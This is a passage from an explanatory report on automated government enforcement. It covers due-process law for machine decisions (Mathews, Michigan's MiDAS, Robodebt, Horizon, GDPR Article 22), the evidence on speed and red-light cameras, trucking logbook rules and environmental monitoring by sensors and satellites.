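Eldridge lost. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. The court now reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on need and that decisions about them rested mostly on medical reports, which officials can judge on paper. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and would receive back pay if he won, although the process took more than a year. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing to indications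 that the family had lost their home and furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. One figure was 58.6%, the share of decisions reversed at a late stage of appeal. The other was 3.3%, the same reversals as a share of a much larger number of decisions. The court gave neither figure much weight, partly because people could submit new medical evidence during an appeal.

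The test leads to different results for a small fine and a benefit cut-off. Suppose a hearing costs $150 and always reveals any mistake.

| | Camera fine | Benefit cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost if the decision is wrong | $50 | $3,500 (ten weeks without $350) |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Hearings needed to prevent one mistake | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of preventing one mistake | $7,500 | $750 |

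Holding a hearing before every $50 fine would be a poor use of money, so a later hearing for drivers who want one is probably enough. The benefit claimant should get a hearing first, because even if the agency eventually repays the $3,500, that person has to live without it for ten weeks. The Supreme Court's test involves more than sums like these, and the Court said that cost alone does not decide the matter.

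Some safeguards are worth having even for the small fine in the table. The notice can include the photograph, the measured speed and the limit in force at almost no cost, since the computer already stores them. Few camera penalties are that small. Queensland's fines for using a phone while driving are far larger, and drivers can also lose their licences, which strengthens the case for a better procedure.

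The test has a weakness when applied to automated enforcement, because the court wrote that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A missing parking zone on one street is a rare exception among all of a city's tickets, but it makes nearly every ticket on that street wrong.

### Technological due process

The test also undervalues challenges to software, as the law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, which kept no record of the facts and rules behind its decisions. Its questions for food stamp applicants included whether they were beggars. A programming error had also apparently imposed illegal income and asset limits on breast cancer patients who relied on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

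Citron wanted courts to count the future errors that examining a system's code could prevent. Suppose a child loses Medicaid coverage worth $5,000, and only a $50,000 examination of the code could show why. For that child's case alone, the examination costs ten times as much as it could save. But if the same fault would cut off another 1,000 children, finding it would protect another $5 million of coverage.

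Citron's central proposal is an audit trail that records, for each case, the facts entered, who entered them, and every rule the program applied. The agency could then tell the person the actual reasons for its decision. She also wanted hearing officers to be trained about people's tendency to trust computers, and to explain in detail whenever they relied on a computer's finding. Agencies would publish their source code and, before launch and whenever the policy changed, run the software on test cases designed by independent policy experts. She thought agencies should not automate a rule under which an official "may" act, advice that would have helped Australia's employment department in 2022.

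An audit trail would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because any welfare lawyer who read one would have noticed that yearly income was being divided by 26. An audit trail is less useful for a learned model. Citron was writing about software that followed written rules, which could be recorded. For a phone-detection camera, the nearest equivalent would be the photograph, the software's score, the version in use and its error rate on similar pictures. A driver can argue from the photograph, but the rest is mainly useful to an expert.

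Citron later extended the argument with Ryan Calo in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that the case for giving agencies power rests on their expertise and ability to adapt, so an agency that gives these up to software undermines its own authority. They support agencies adopting technology, but only where it strengthens those qualities.

### What Michigan told the people it accused

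Michigan's unemployment agency did not tell people why it suspected them of fraud, although this would have been one of the easiest safeguards to provide. When MiDAS, its fraud software, flagged a claim, the claimant received a questionnaire stating that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised". The form warned of penalties of two to four times the overpayment, and possibly prosecution, for anyone who had lied, but it did not identify the suspected lie.

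The system automatically issued a fraud finding against anyone who failed to reply in time or chose certain multiple-choice answers. The notice that followed read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits". In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that these forms fell well short of adequate notice. It applied the *Mathews* test and found the interests easy to weigh, since claimants could lose money they needed for food and rent, while the state only had to add a basic reason to a form letter. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the automatic fraud findings.

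Claimants also alleged that many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it only to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. Unread notices make silence very weak evidence of fraud. Suppose one in five of the people flagged is guilty. If the notices reach everyone, perhaps 10% of the innocent and 70% of the guilty fail to reply, and a silent person is 64% likely to be guilty. If so many notices go unread that 60% of the innocent fail to reply, and the figure for the guilty stays at 70%, that likelihood falls to 23%, barely above the 20% for everyone flagged.

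Replying did not necessarily help. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time through its website. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued that September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void". It later returned his money.

In his case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the state can owe damages for violating its own constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The majority had to assume the allegations were true, and the state agreed to settle three months later, so no trial tested them.

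The settlement covered fewer people than the agency had accused. The court had ruled in 2019 that the six-month period for bringing a claim began when the agency took someone's money, which reduced the number who qualified, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). Lawyers received 9,989 submissions through a website for possible claimants, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*, but fewer than a third as many people were due a payment.

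The federal case, brought by Patti Jo Cahoo and others, ended less clearly. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc.* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the due process claim go ahead. It rejected the officials' argument that the software, rather than they, had caused the harm, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself."

But by 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* had shrunk to four claimants. The evidence showed that they had all stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. It had sent them notices with 30 days to appeal, and took money from them only months or years later. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she testified that she might not have read the form. American officials are personally liable only if they break "clearly established" law. The Sixth Circuit found no earlier ruling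 that covered such facts, so it granted two supervisors immunity. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, so officials who send similar forms in future could raise the same defence.

### Making the owner answer

Queensland presumes that a car's owner is liable for camera offences, while Britain makes it an offence for the owner to refuse to name the driver.

In 2000 a camera recorded Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph on a stretch of motorway with a temporary 40 mph limit. He told the police that he had been driving, and later tried to keep that admission out of court. Idris Francis, whose car had done 47 mph in a 30 mph zone, refused to say who had been driving. A court fined him £750, ordered him to pay £250 in costs and gave him three penalty points. Both men complained that the law had forced them to incriminate themselves.

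In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to two against car owners who had been required to say who was driving. It drew on an earlier opinion by Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, who had pointed out that the police ask one simple question, that the penalty for refusing to answer is moderate, and that people who own cars know they are dangerous and closely regulated. Owners also have a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not reasonably have found out. The court reached the same result for Austrian owners in *Luckhof and Spanner v. Austria* (2008). In 2004 it had already accepted a Dutch law that fines the owner whoever was driving, with a few exceptions such as theft.

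These rulings give much less support to schemes that make people disprove more complicated accusations. The police wrote to O'Halloran ten days after the offence and to Francis after seven, when an owner can usually remember who had the car. Michigan began investigating Cahoo almost a year after her benefits ended and found her guilty a year after that. Robodebt's demands for old payslips often came later still. It is reasonable to ask the accused for a fact they can supply more easily than the enforcer, but they lose that advantage as the months pass.

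### Discounts for paying early

Councils in England halve a parking penalty for anyone who pays within 14 days. The discount reduces administrative work and discourages innocent drivers from challenging the penalty.

Suppose a penalty is £100, or £50 if the driver pays early. Contesting it forfeits the discount and takes time that the driver values at £20. If the chance of winning is w, contesting costs the driver £20 + (1 − w) × £100 on average, which is less than £50 only if w is above 70%. If there were no discount, the driver would compare that cost with £100, and contesting would be worthwhile if w were above 20%. The discount therefore leads a driver with a 50% chance of winning to pay rather than contest.

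A council can keep most of the saving without this effect by offering the discount again to drivers whose first challenge fails. Contesting then costs £20 for a chance to save £50, which is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40%. Government guidance encourages English councils to do this for drivers who challenge a ticket within the 14 days.

### Who can check the device

German courts treat a reading from an approved speed camera as reliable unless someone gives them a specific reason to doubt it. The evidence needed to raise that doubt is often in data that only the authorities hold. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a driver's right to a fair trial includes, in principle, access to measurement data outside the case file. The driver has to ask in good time, and the data must be relevant to the accusation.

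That right is of little use if the camera keeps no data. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland overturned a speeding conviction because the device had not stored its raw measurements. In 2023 the federal court dismissed a case brought by drivers who wanted a similar rule nationally, finding that they had not argued it adequately. German drivers can therefore inspect any data that exist, but they have no general right to require that cameras store them.

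The most serious case of misplaced trust in computer evidence involved the Post Office, a state-owned British company. It prosecuted people who ran its branches when its accounting software, Horizon, reported missing money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. Faults in the software could make it report shortfalls when no money was missing.

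English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they used its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had access to the fault records that would have provided such evidence, but branch managers did not. When the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the faults. The Post Office had in effect required defendants to prove that no money was missing.

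Most computer records are accurate, and a prosecutor who had to prove that every till and email server worked properly would have little time for other work. But the law could let an enforcer rely on the presumption that a computer was working properly only after handing over the system's error logs, test results and history of software changes. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the rule.

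### The law in late 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards. A separate directive has a similar rule for the police and criminal courts.

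The EU's Court of Justice has made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on that score. By the same reasoning, an official's signature may not take a decision outside Article 22 if the official nearly always follows the machine's output.

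In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

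The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

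Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. This moves British law towards correcting automated decisions afterwards, which works only if people contest them.

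The United States has no general equivalent. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to offer the people affected a timely human review. These instructions do not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance. In September 2015 the Department of Labor told Michigan that a fraud finding "may not be made by an automated system". The director of Michigan's unemployment agency replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules, although she had already switched off the automated findings.

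Australia's Robodebt inquiry recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate reform will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how they use computers to make significant decisions. Such a disclosure would probably have done little to help someone who received a Robodebt notice.

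### Why one successful appeal changes little

Suppose a faulty formula wrongly penalises 10,000 people and 3% of them appeal. If 40 hearing officers share the 300 appeals, each sees seven or eight of them in a year, among hundreds of unrelated cases. The officers may cancel all 300 penalties without anyone noticing that they had the same cause, so the other 9,700 people still have to pay.

Most people who appeal also have no lawyer to look for a pattern. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court observed that most welfare recipients could not write effectively about their case or afford professional help. A lawyer would rarely take a case over a $50 fine, and someone who wins an appeal has little reason to investigate the system that issued the fine. The challenge that exposed the English motorway camera fault was a lucky exception.

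An agency can also accept rulings against it in individual cases and continue the same practice in others. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears Australian welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that Robodebt's averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal, and it continued averaging until late 2019. The claimants in those cases got the right result, but other people with the same problem had no way of finding out about the rulings.

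### Correcting cases in bulk

An enforcer can use a successful appeal to find similar mistakes. Whoever decides the appeal would record the reason for the error. If that reason could affect other people, such as a wrong speed limit or a faulty formula, the enforcer would search its records for every case with the same camera, dates or calculation. It would stop collecting money in those cases, decide them again and send refunds without waiting for anyone to apply. New York did much of this when it cancelled mistaken bus-lane tickets.

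The search requires something like Citron's audit trail. Without one, an enforcer may have to drop sound cases along with the faulty ones, as English police did after the camera fault. The enforcer also needs somebody to notice the pattern. It could count successful appeals for each camera or rule and automatically suspend penalties when the number is unusually high, say five in a month from a camera that normally has none.

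By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 of the Horizon convictions, and many of the people convicted did not want to go back to court. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring individual appeals. Ministers accepted that this would clear some people who had stolen money.

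For ordinary fines, clearing everyone can be both cheaper and kinder than checking each case. Suppose 10,000 people each paid $300 because of a faulty formula, and 20% of them had broken the rule. Checking every case at $100 each would cost $1 million, while refunding everyone would give $600,000 to people who did not deserve it. If only these sums matter, an enforcer should cancel every case when the share of real violators multiplied by the fine is less than the cost of one check. Cancelling every driving ban, however, could put dangerous drivers back on the road, so the enforcer could instead suspend the doubtful bans and check the drivers with the worst records first.

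## How drivers respond to automated enforcement

A speeding fine can be accurate and easy to appeal without making the road safer, because its effect on safety depends on what drivers do once they know about the camera. They may slow down, but they can also brake for the camera and speed up again, take another road, or get somebody else to accept the penalty points.

### General deterrence, local deterrence and displacement

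New York City found that speeding fell by an average of 73% at its fixed cameras in 750 school zones, according to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026). Several different changes in driving could explain this drop.

Under general deterrence, the risk of a fine makes people drive more slowly everywhere, including on roads without cameras. Under local deterrence, they slow down only where they expect a camera. Displacement occurs when the violation or its harm shifts to a place, time or form that the system does not monitor, such as when a driver avoids the camera by speeding down a residential street.

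Researchers cannot separate these effects using only speeds recorded at the camera. They would need speed and crash data from before and after installation at the camera, at several distances on either side of it, on likely alternative routes, and on similar roads too far away to be affected. They would also need traffic counts, since a road can have fewer crashes because fewer people use it.

The distant roads matter because a camera can also affect crashes on nearby roads, which makes them a misleading comparison. If a camera cuts crashes by 20% where it stands and by 5% on the next road, comparing the two roads will show a cut of about 16%. If the camera instead pushes traffic onto the next road and raises crashes there by 5%, the same comparison will show a cut of about 24%.

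The College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, an evidence summary written for British police, draws on a review of 51 studies and notes that those studies did not contain enough information to test how cameras deter people.

### Why crashes fall even where a camera does nothing

Governments usually put cameras where there have been many crashes. The threshold in British guidelines was four fatal or serious crashes and eight injury crashes per kilometre in the previous three years. Some of these places are unusually dangerous, but others have just had a run of bad luck, and crashes there would probably have fallen even without a camera. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

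If 100 equally dangerous stretches of road average ten crashes each in three years, about eight of them will have 15 or more by chance alone, and those eight will average about 16. If the government puts an empty camera box on each of the eight and drivers ignore it, the average there will probably fall to about ten over the next three years, and the boxes will seem to have cut crashes by 38%.

Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, estimated this effect for 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. They used each road's traffic and layout to predict how many crashes it would normally have, then divided the observed change in crashes within 500 metres of the cameras into four parts.

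| Percentage points of the change | All injury crashes | Fatal and serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | −5 | −18 |
| National trend | +4 | −5 |
| Traffic moving to other roads | −5 | −5 |
| Slower or more careful driving | −19 | −6 |
| **Observed change** | **−26** | **−34** |

The parts in the first column do not add up exactly because of rounding. For injury crashes as a whole, most of the improvement came from changes in how people drove. For fatal and serious crashes, more than half came from regression to the mean, and the 6% that the researchers attributed to driving could easily be due to chance. The crashes avoided because traffic moved to other roads may have happened there instead, and the study did not cover those roads.

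A larger study of 771 English cameras, *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019), found a similar problem. The researchers first compared camera sites with randomly chosen points on the road network, which suggested a 34% fall in crashes. When they instead used places with similar crash records, traffic and road layouts, the estimate dropped to about 15%.

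The choice of where to put cameras can also make them look less effective than they are. *Geographic determinants of goods vehicle speeding in British cities* found about 45% more speeding incidents on stretches of road with cameras than on those without, after allowing for other features of the road. This is probably because authorities install cameras where people speed. Close to the camera, the rate of speeding was 17% lower.

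### How much speed cameras help

*Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* (Høye, 2014) combined 63 estimates from 15 studies and found that speed cameras cut crashes by about 20%. The review of 51 studies that the College of Policing relies on found a 19% reduction. The two reviews probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, both figures are close to what Mountain and Graham found after correcting for regression to the mean.

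The largest study, Tang's (2017) *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, used data on 2,548 fixed cameras across Great Britain to compare places that had just received a camera with places that would receive one later. Both groups were dangerous enough to qualify for a camera, so they should be more alike than roads with and without cameras. Crashes within 500 metres of a camera fell by 17% to 39%, depending on the method, and by 20% in Tang's preferred estimate.

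This design may not fully remove regression to the mean. The preferred estimate uses the last three years before each later camera arrived, and crashes in those years helped get the site chosen. Crashes at the comparison sites may therefore have been unusually high by chance, which would make the new cameras look more effective than they were.

Tang's best-known figure, that another 1,000 cameras would save 190 lives a year, is probably much too high. Tang left out sites with no deaths during the period, so the figure is based on only 426 of the 1,481 cameras in the preferred estimate. If cameras at the other sites saved nobody, it would be about 55. Tang's cost estimate is also too high, because it treats all 1.24 minutes that a driver takes to cover the kilometre around a camera as delay. At the speeds Tang assumes, the camera adds only about 12 seconds.

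Effects on deaths are hard to estimate because deaths at any one site are rare. Høye found a 51% fall in fatal crashes but warned that regression to the mean may have affected this estimate. Results for all crashes also vary widely. In Barcelona, injury crashes fell by 27% after the city installed cameras, but *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions* reports no effect on the city's arterial roads.

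Some of this variation depends on how much road the researchers include. A camera that prevents two crashes a year cuts crashes by 40% on a short stretch that would otherwise have five, but by only 10% on a longer stretch that would have 20. *Evaluations of Speed Camera Interventions Can Deliver a Wide Range of Outcomes* (2022) found that studies measured anything from 150 metres around a camera to an entire state. The evidence that cameras reduce crashes nearby is strong, but enforcers can't expect the same percentage reduction everywhere.

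### Braking and speeding up again

Some drivers brake for a speed camera and then accelerate, which is called the kangaroo effect. In *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014) found a clear kangaroo effect at two cameras on motorways in Flanders, Belgium. They measured speeds at five points, from 3 km before each camera to 3.8 km after it. The average speed fell by 6.4 km/h at the cameras, and the odds of speeding fell by 80%. Speeds hardly changed before or beyond the cameras.

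Slowing down at a camera and speeding up again afterwards is local deterrence, and it does not prove displacement. If a driver who used to do 130 km/h all the way now slows to 120 at the camera and returns to 130, the road beyond is as dangerous as before. Displacement would mean that the driver now goes faster than before on that stretch, say at 135, to make up the lost time. The braking could also cause crashes, though Høye found no sign that it raised crash numbers overall.

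Studies disagree about how cameras affect crashes further away. Mountain and colleagues found fewer crashes in every distance band up to 1 km from the camera, although the reductions beyond 250 metres were small enough that they could be due to chance. Seattle reported 18% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists at its camera sites and 5% fewer on adjacent stretches. Tang found no benefit beyond 700 metres and hints of a small increase in crashes beyond 1.5 km. Mountain's data stopped at 1 km, so the two British studies, Mountain's and Tang's, could both be right.

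The main evidence for a harmful kangaroo effect comes from Bogotá, Colombia. The city had 90 fixed cameras on its main roads by May 2020, when it began issuing fines. Researchers compared deaths and injuries on those roads with those in earlier years and on roads without cameras. Deaths fell by about 21% where the cameras stood. But in 2021 motorcyclist deaths rose sharply within 500 metres of a camera, and the researchers concluded that riders were speeding up to compensate.

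The Bogotá study had no speed measurements, and the nearby stretches lay on both sides of the cameras. Motorcycle ownership had also grown quickly during the pandemic, and most of these roads had received a lower speed limit at about the same time. Faster traffic should also have endangered pedestrians, but there was no such effect among them. The results suggest that some crashes may have moved to the nearby stretches, but they cannot show that speeding moved there too.

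The findings conflict partly because drivers returning to their normal speed after passing a camera affect the speed data but add no crashes. Drivers also have more room to accelerate on a long motorway than on a city street with traffic lights. Studies that count crashes over a kilometre or two have few crashes to compare and only a small change to detect, so they can miss a real effect or show one by chance.

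### Passing the points to somebody else

Queensland law presumes that a vehicle's owner was driving, but the penalty can be transferred to another person. In July 2022, the state raised its speeding fines and increased the penalty for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit from one demerit point to three. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) studied the effects of these changes in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*.

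Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, so the picture does not always show the driver's face. For offences these cameras caught in the 11–12 km/h band, the share of fines transferred to another driver rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 60%. Fixed cameras photograph cars from the front, and transfers of their fines did not clearly rise.

The researchers cannot tell from the records which nominations were false. An owner who used to pay a relative's fine might now name the real driver to avoid three points. But honest nominations should have risen for fixed cameras as well, so false ones are the more likely explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because in the researchers' main test transfers did not jump by a statistically significant amount at the date of the change.

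The tougher penalty also deterred people. Among drivers caught by fixed cameras in that band, the share with another recorded speeding offence within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. There was no comparable fall where only the fine increased. Transfers made up only about 2% of fines, so they probably explain little of the fall.

### Red-light cameras in Houston

Houston had red-light cameras at 66 intersections when its residents narrowly voted to ban them in November 2010. The city switched them all off, regardless of each intersection's recent crash record, so regression to the mean was much less of a problem than when a city chooses where to install cameras. This gave economists an unusually good test of the cameras' effects. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) used 12 years of police records to compare these intersections with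 similar ones in Houston that had never had cameras.

After the red-light cameras were removed, crashes in which one car hits another at an angle, the kind the cameras are meant to prevent, rose by 26%. All other crashes, including rear-end collisions, fell by 18%. Angle crashes make up only about a third of the total at a typical intersection, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Total crashes fell by 3%, which could be due to chance, and the researchers found no evidence that injuries had increased. A comparison with Dallas, which kept its cameras, gave similar results.

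In the cameras' last financial year, those at a single intersection produced 17,055 tickets, nearly as many as the 17,282 issued across the whole city in the year after the ban. Other research has found that people run far fewer red lights once a camera is in place.

To explain why this did not make the intersections safer, Gallagher and Fisher consider a driver who is close to the lights when they turn yellow. The driver can brake hard and risk being hit from behind, or continue and risk a fine and possibly a crash with cross traffic. A camera makes the fine almost certain, so some drivers brake when it would have been safer to continue. Most red-light violations also happen just after the light changes, before cross traffic has entered the intersection, so preventing them prevents few crashes.

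The Houston results may not apply to every city. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* describes one review in which red-light cameras reduced crashes with casualties, and another in which right-angle collisions fell by about 10% while rear-end collisions rose by 40%. In *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (American Economic Association, 2020), Gallagher says that cameras could still work at intersections with many angle crashes year after year, but that he would generally prefer to redesign the intersection, for example as a roundabout.

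### Truckers' hours and truckers' speed

The United States limits the hours truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are dangerous. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. In December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all large trucks to carry an electronic device that records driving time automatically. It had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

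Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested that prediction with federal crash records and data from four million roadside inspections. They compared small haulage firms, most of which installed the devices only when the rule forced them to, with eight large firms that had installed them years earlier.

Drivers complied with the hours limits more often. The share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the rule to 2.5% once the government enforced it strictly, according to Supply Chain Dive. At firms with only one truck, hours violations fell by 43%. But unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% at the same firms, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Crashes among small firms did not fall and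 may have risen.

Many truckers earn more when they cover more miles, so a strict limit on hours gives them a reason to hurry. A driver who used to drive 660 miles in 12 hours, but log only 11, averaged 55 mph. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, the driver has to average 60 mph, and go even faster after any delay.

The study followed firms for only about nine months after the rule took effect, and one-truck businesses differ from large companies in many ways. Inspectors who found fewer hours violations may also have paid more attention to how people drove. That could explain part of the 26% rise, but not why crashes didn't fall as promised.

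### Why harm can stay the same when violations fall

Each machine in these cases records a proxy for the danger: a car's speed at one point, whether it crossed a line after the light turned red, or how long a truck was moving. A penalty gives drivers a reason to change the recorded behaviour in whatever way is easiest for them. Often they do this by driving more safely, but they can also do it by taking a risk that the machine does not record.

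If Δm is the change in measured violations, Δu the change in unmeasured ones, and a and b the average harm that each kind does, then

change in harm = aΔm + bΔu

If a group of small trucking firms started with 100 hours violations and 100 unsafe driving violations, and these changed as they did at the one-truck firms, hours violations would fall by 43 and unsafe driving violations would rise by 26. Total harm would fall only if an average hours violation did at least 60% as much harm as an average unsafe driving violation. Research has found only a fairly limited link between tiredness and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one for unsafe driving, so the new rule could easily have done more harm than good.

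Speed cameras have a better record than red-light cameras because speed is part of the danger. A driver who slows down outside a school is less likely to kill a child there, even if he speeds up again later. Running a red light by half a second is a weaker sign of danger, because the cross traffic is usually still waiting.

An enforcer that counts only measured violations will report success when they fall, whether or not anyone is safer. Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras had this weakness, since auditors could not tell whether the cameras had improved road safety. The same problem arises in pollution control, where factory managers who know when a monitor is running can schedule their dirtiest work for other days.

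### Leaving people fewer ways around the rule

Measuring a car's average speed between two cameras removes most of the benefit of braking at either one. On a 3 km stretch with a 60 km/h limit, anyone who takes less than three minutes has been speeding somewhere on it. Høye found that average-speed cameras cut crashes by 30%, compared with 20% for ordinary speed cameras, and cut fatal and serious-injury crashes by 56%. Those figures come from only four studies, probably of different kinds of road, so the method may not account for the whole difference. Drivers can still speed before the first camera and after the second.

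Mobile cameras work differently because they make it harder for drivers to know where to slow down. In one programme that included hidden mobile cameras, deaths and injuries fell by 29% in the areas where the cameras operated and by 19% across the wider road network. This is some of the better evidence for general deterrence. But the College of Policing's review found no overall difference between hidden and visible cameras. Navigation apps also now warn drivers about many cameras of both kinds.

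Other fixes depend on how people get around the rule. A camera that photographs the driver's face makes it harder to blame somebody else. A trucking firm could pay its drivers by the hour so they don't lose money by keeping to a safe speed.

Machines can sometimes prevent violations instead of punishing them. *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?* (2026) examined 19.5 million e-scooter trips from before and after a December 2023 ban on trips without a speed cap. The shares of trips with harsh acceleration and harsh braking each fell by five to six percentage points. Riders did not compensate by riding more roughly, because the cap left them little to gain from it.

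No design can prevent every other way drivers might respond, so an enforcer also has to check behaviour that its machines do not record. Officers were still stopping trucks and noting how people drove, so researchers could see that truckers were driving less safely. If the government had replaced those inspections with the electronic logs, its records would have shown only that compliance had improved.

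## Enforcing environmental rules with sensors and satellites

Polluters adapt to monitoring much as drivers do, by changing when, where and how they break the rule. Environmental enforcers also have more trouble identifying the offender than traffic enforcers, whose speed cameras photograph number plates. A satellite may show only that methane is drifting across an oil field where several companies work.

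### How a signal becomes a case

A continuous emissions monitor draws gas from a factory chimney and measures a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide every few minutes. The factory's permit already names the company responsible. One high reading is not necessarily a violation, because the limit may apply to the average over an hour or a month.

The US sulphur dioxide programme for power plants uses monitor readings to penalise excess emissions almost automatically. Each plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits, and after the end of the year the EPA compares the plant's monitored total with its allowances. A plant that falls short owes a fixed sum for each excess ton, and the agency does not have to bring a case first. If the monitor fails, the plant has to fill the gap with assumed readings, which become less favourable as failures grow longer and more frequent, so the plant gains little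 by switching the monitor off.

City air stations measure the air people breathe, which mixes emissions from thousands of exhausts and chimneys, so they can show that a city exceeds a pollution limit but not which factory caused it. Governments mostly use them to judge local officials, who may also run the stations.

Since 2004, Brazil's national space institute has used a system called DETER to look for forest clearing in the Amazon. The institute compares new satellite images with older ones and sends alerts to IBAMA, the federal environmental agency. Officials lay each alert over a map of rural properties to find out who holds the land and whether they had permission to clear it. The map is the least reliable part of this process, because landholders draw their own boundaries in the official registry, claims overlap, and much of the clearing takes place on public land.

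Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a satellite can detect it in reflected sunlight. Usually, a satellite with a wide view, such as the European Sentinel-5P, first finds an area with high methane levels, and one with a narrower view then looks for the plume's source. Analysts compare the source's location with maps of wells, pipelines and landfills. ESA's *Sentinel-5P data used in new methane detection system* (2022) describes the satellite's part in the United Nations' alert system.

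The figures below are approximate and assume good conditions.

| System | Detail | Smallest reliable detection | Usual delay | Link to an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimney monitor | One chimney | A few parts per million | Minutes to an hour | Permit |
| City air station | Air at one point | A few micrograms per cubic metre | About an hour | None |
| DETER, original version | 250 m pixels | 25 hectares | About two weeks | Property map |
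| DETER, current version | 60 m pixels | 3 hectares | Days, or longer under cloud | Property map |
| Sentinel-5P | 5.5 by 7 km pixels | 10 tonnes of methane an hour | Days | Needs a finer image |
| Finer methane satellites | 20 to 60 m pixels | 0.1 to 3 tonnes an hour | Days | Map of facilities |

A methane image shows how much gas is in the air, not how fast it is escaping. Analysts estimate the rate from the extra mass of methane in the plume (M), the wind speed (U) and the plume's length (L):

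emission rate = M × U / L

If a plume 1,000 metres long contains 15 kg of extra methane and the wind is blowing at 2 metres a second, the source is emitting 0.03 kg a second, or 108 kg an hour. If the wind is actually blowing at 1.5 metres a second, the source is emitting 81 kg an hour. The US programme for large leaks has a threshold of 100 kg an hour, so a small error in the wind speed could determine whether the rule applies.

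Satellites also miss leaks that start and stop. Suppose one passes over a site every five days and half the passes are cloudy, leaving about 36 useful images a year. A source that leaks at random 10% of the time has a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of them, but a single one-day release has only a 10% chance.

### Faked readings and predictable monitors

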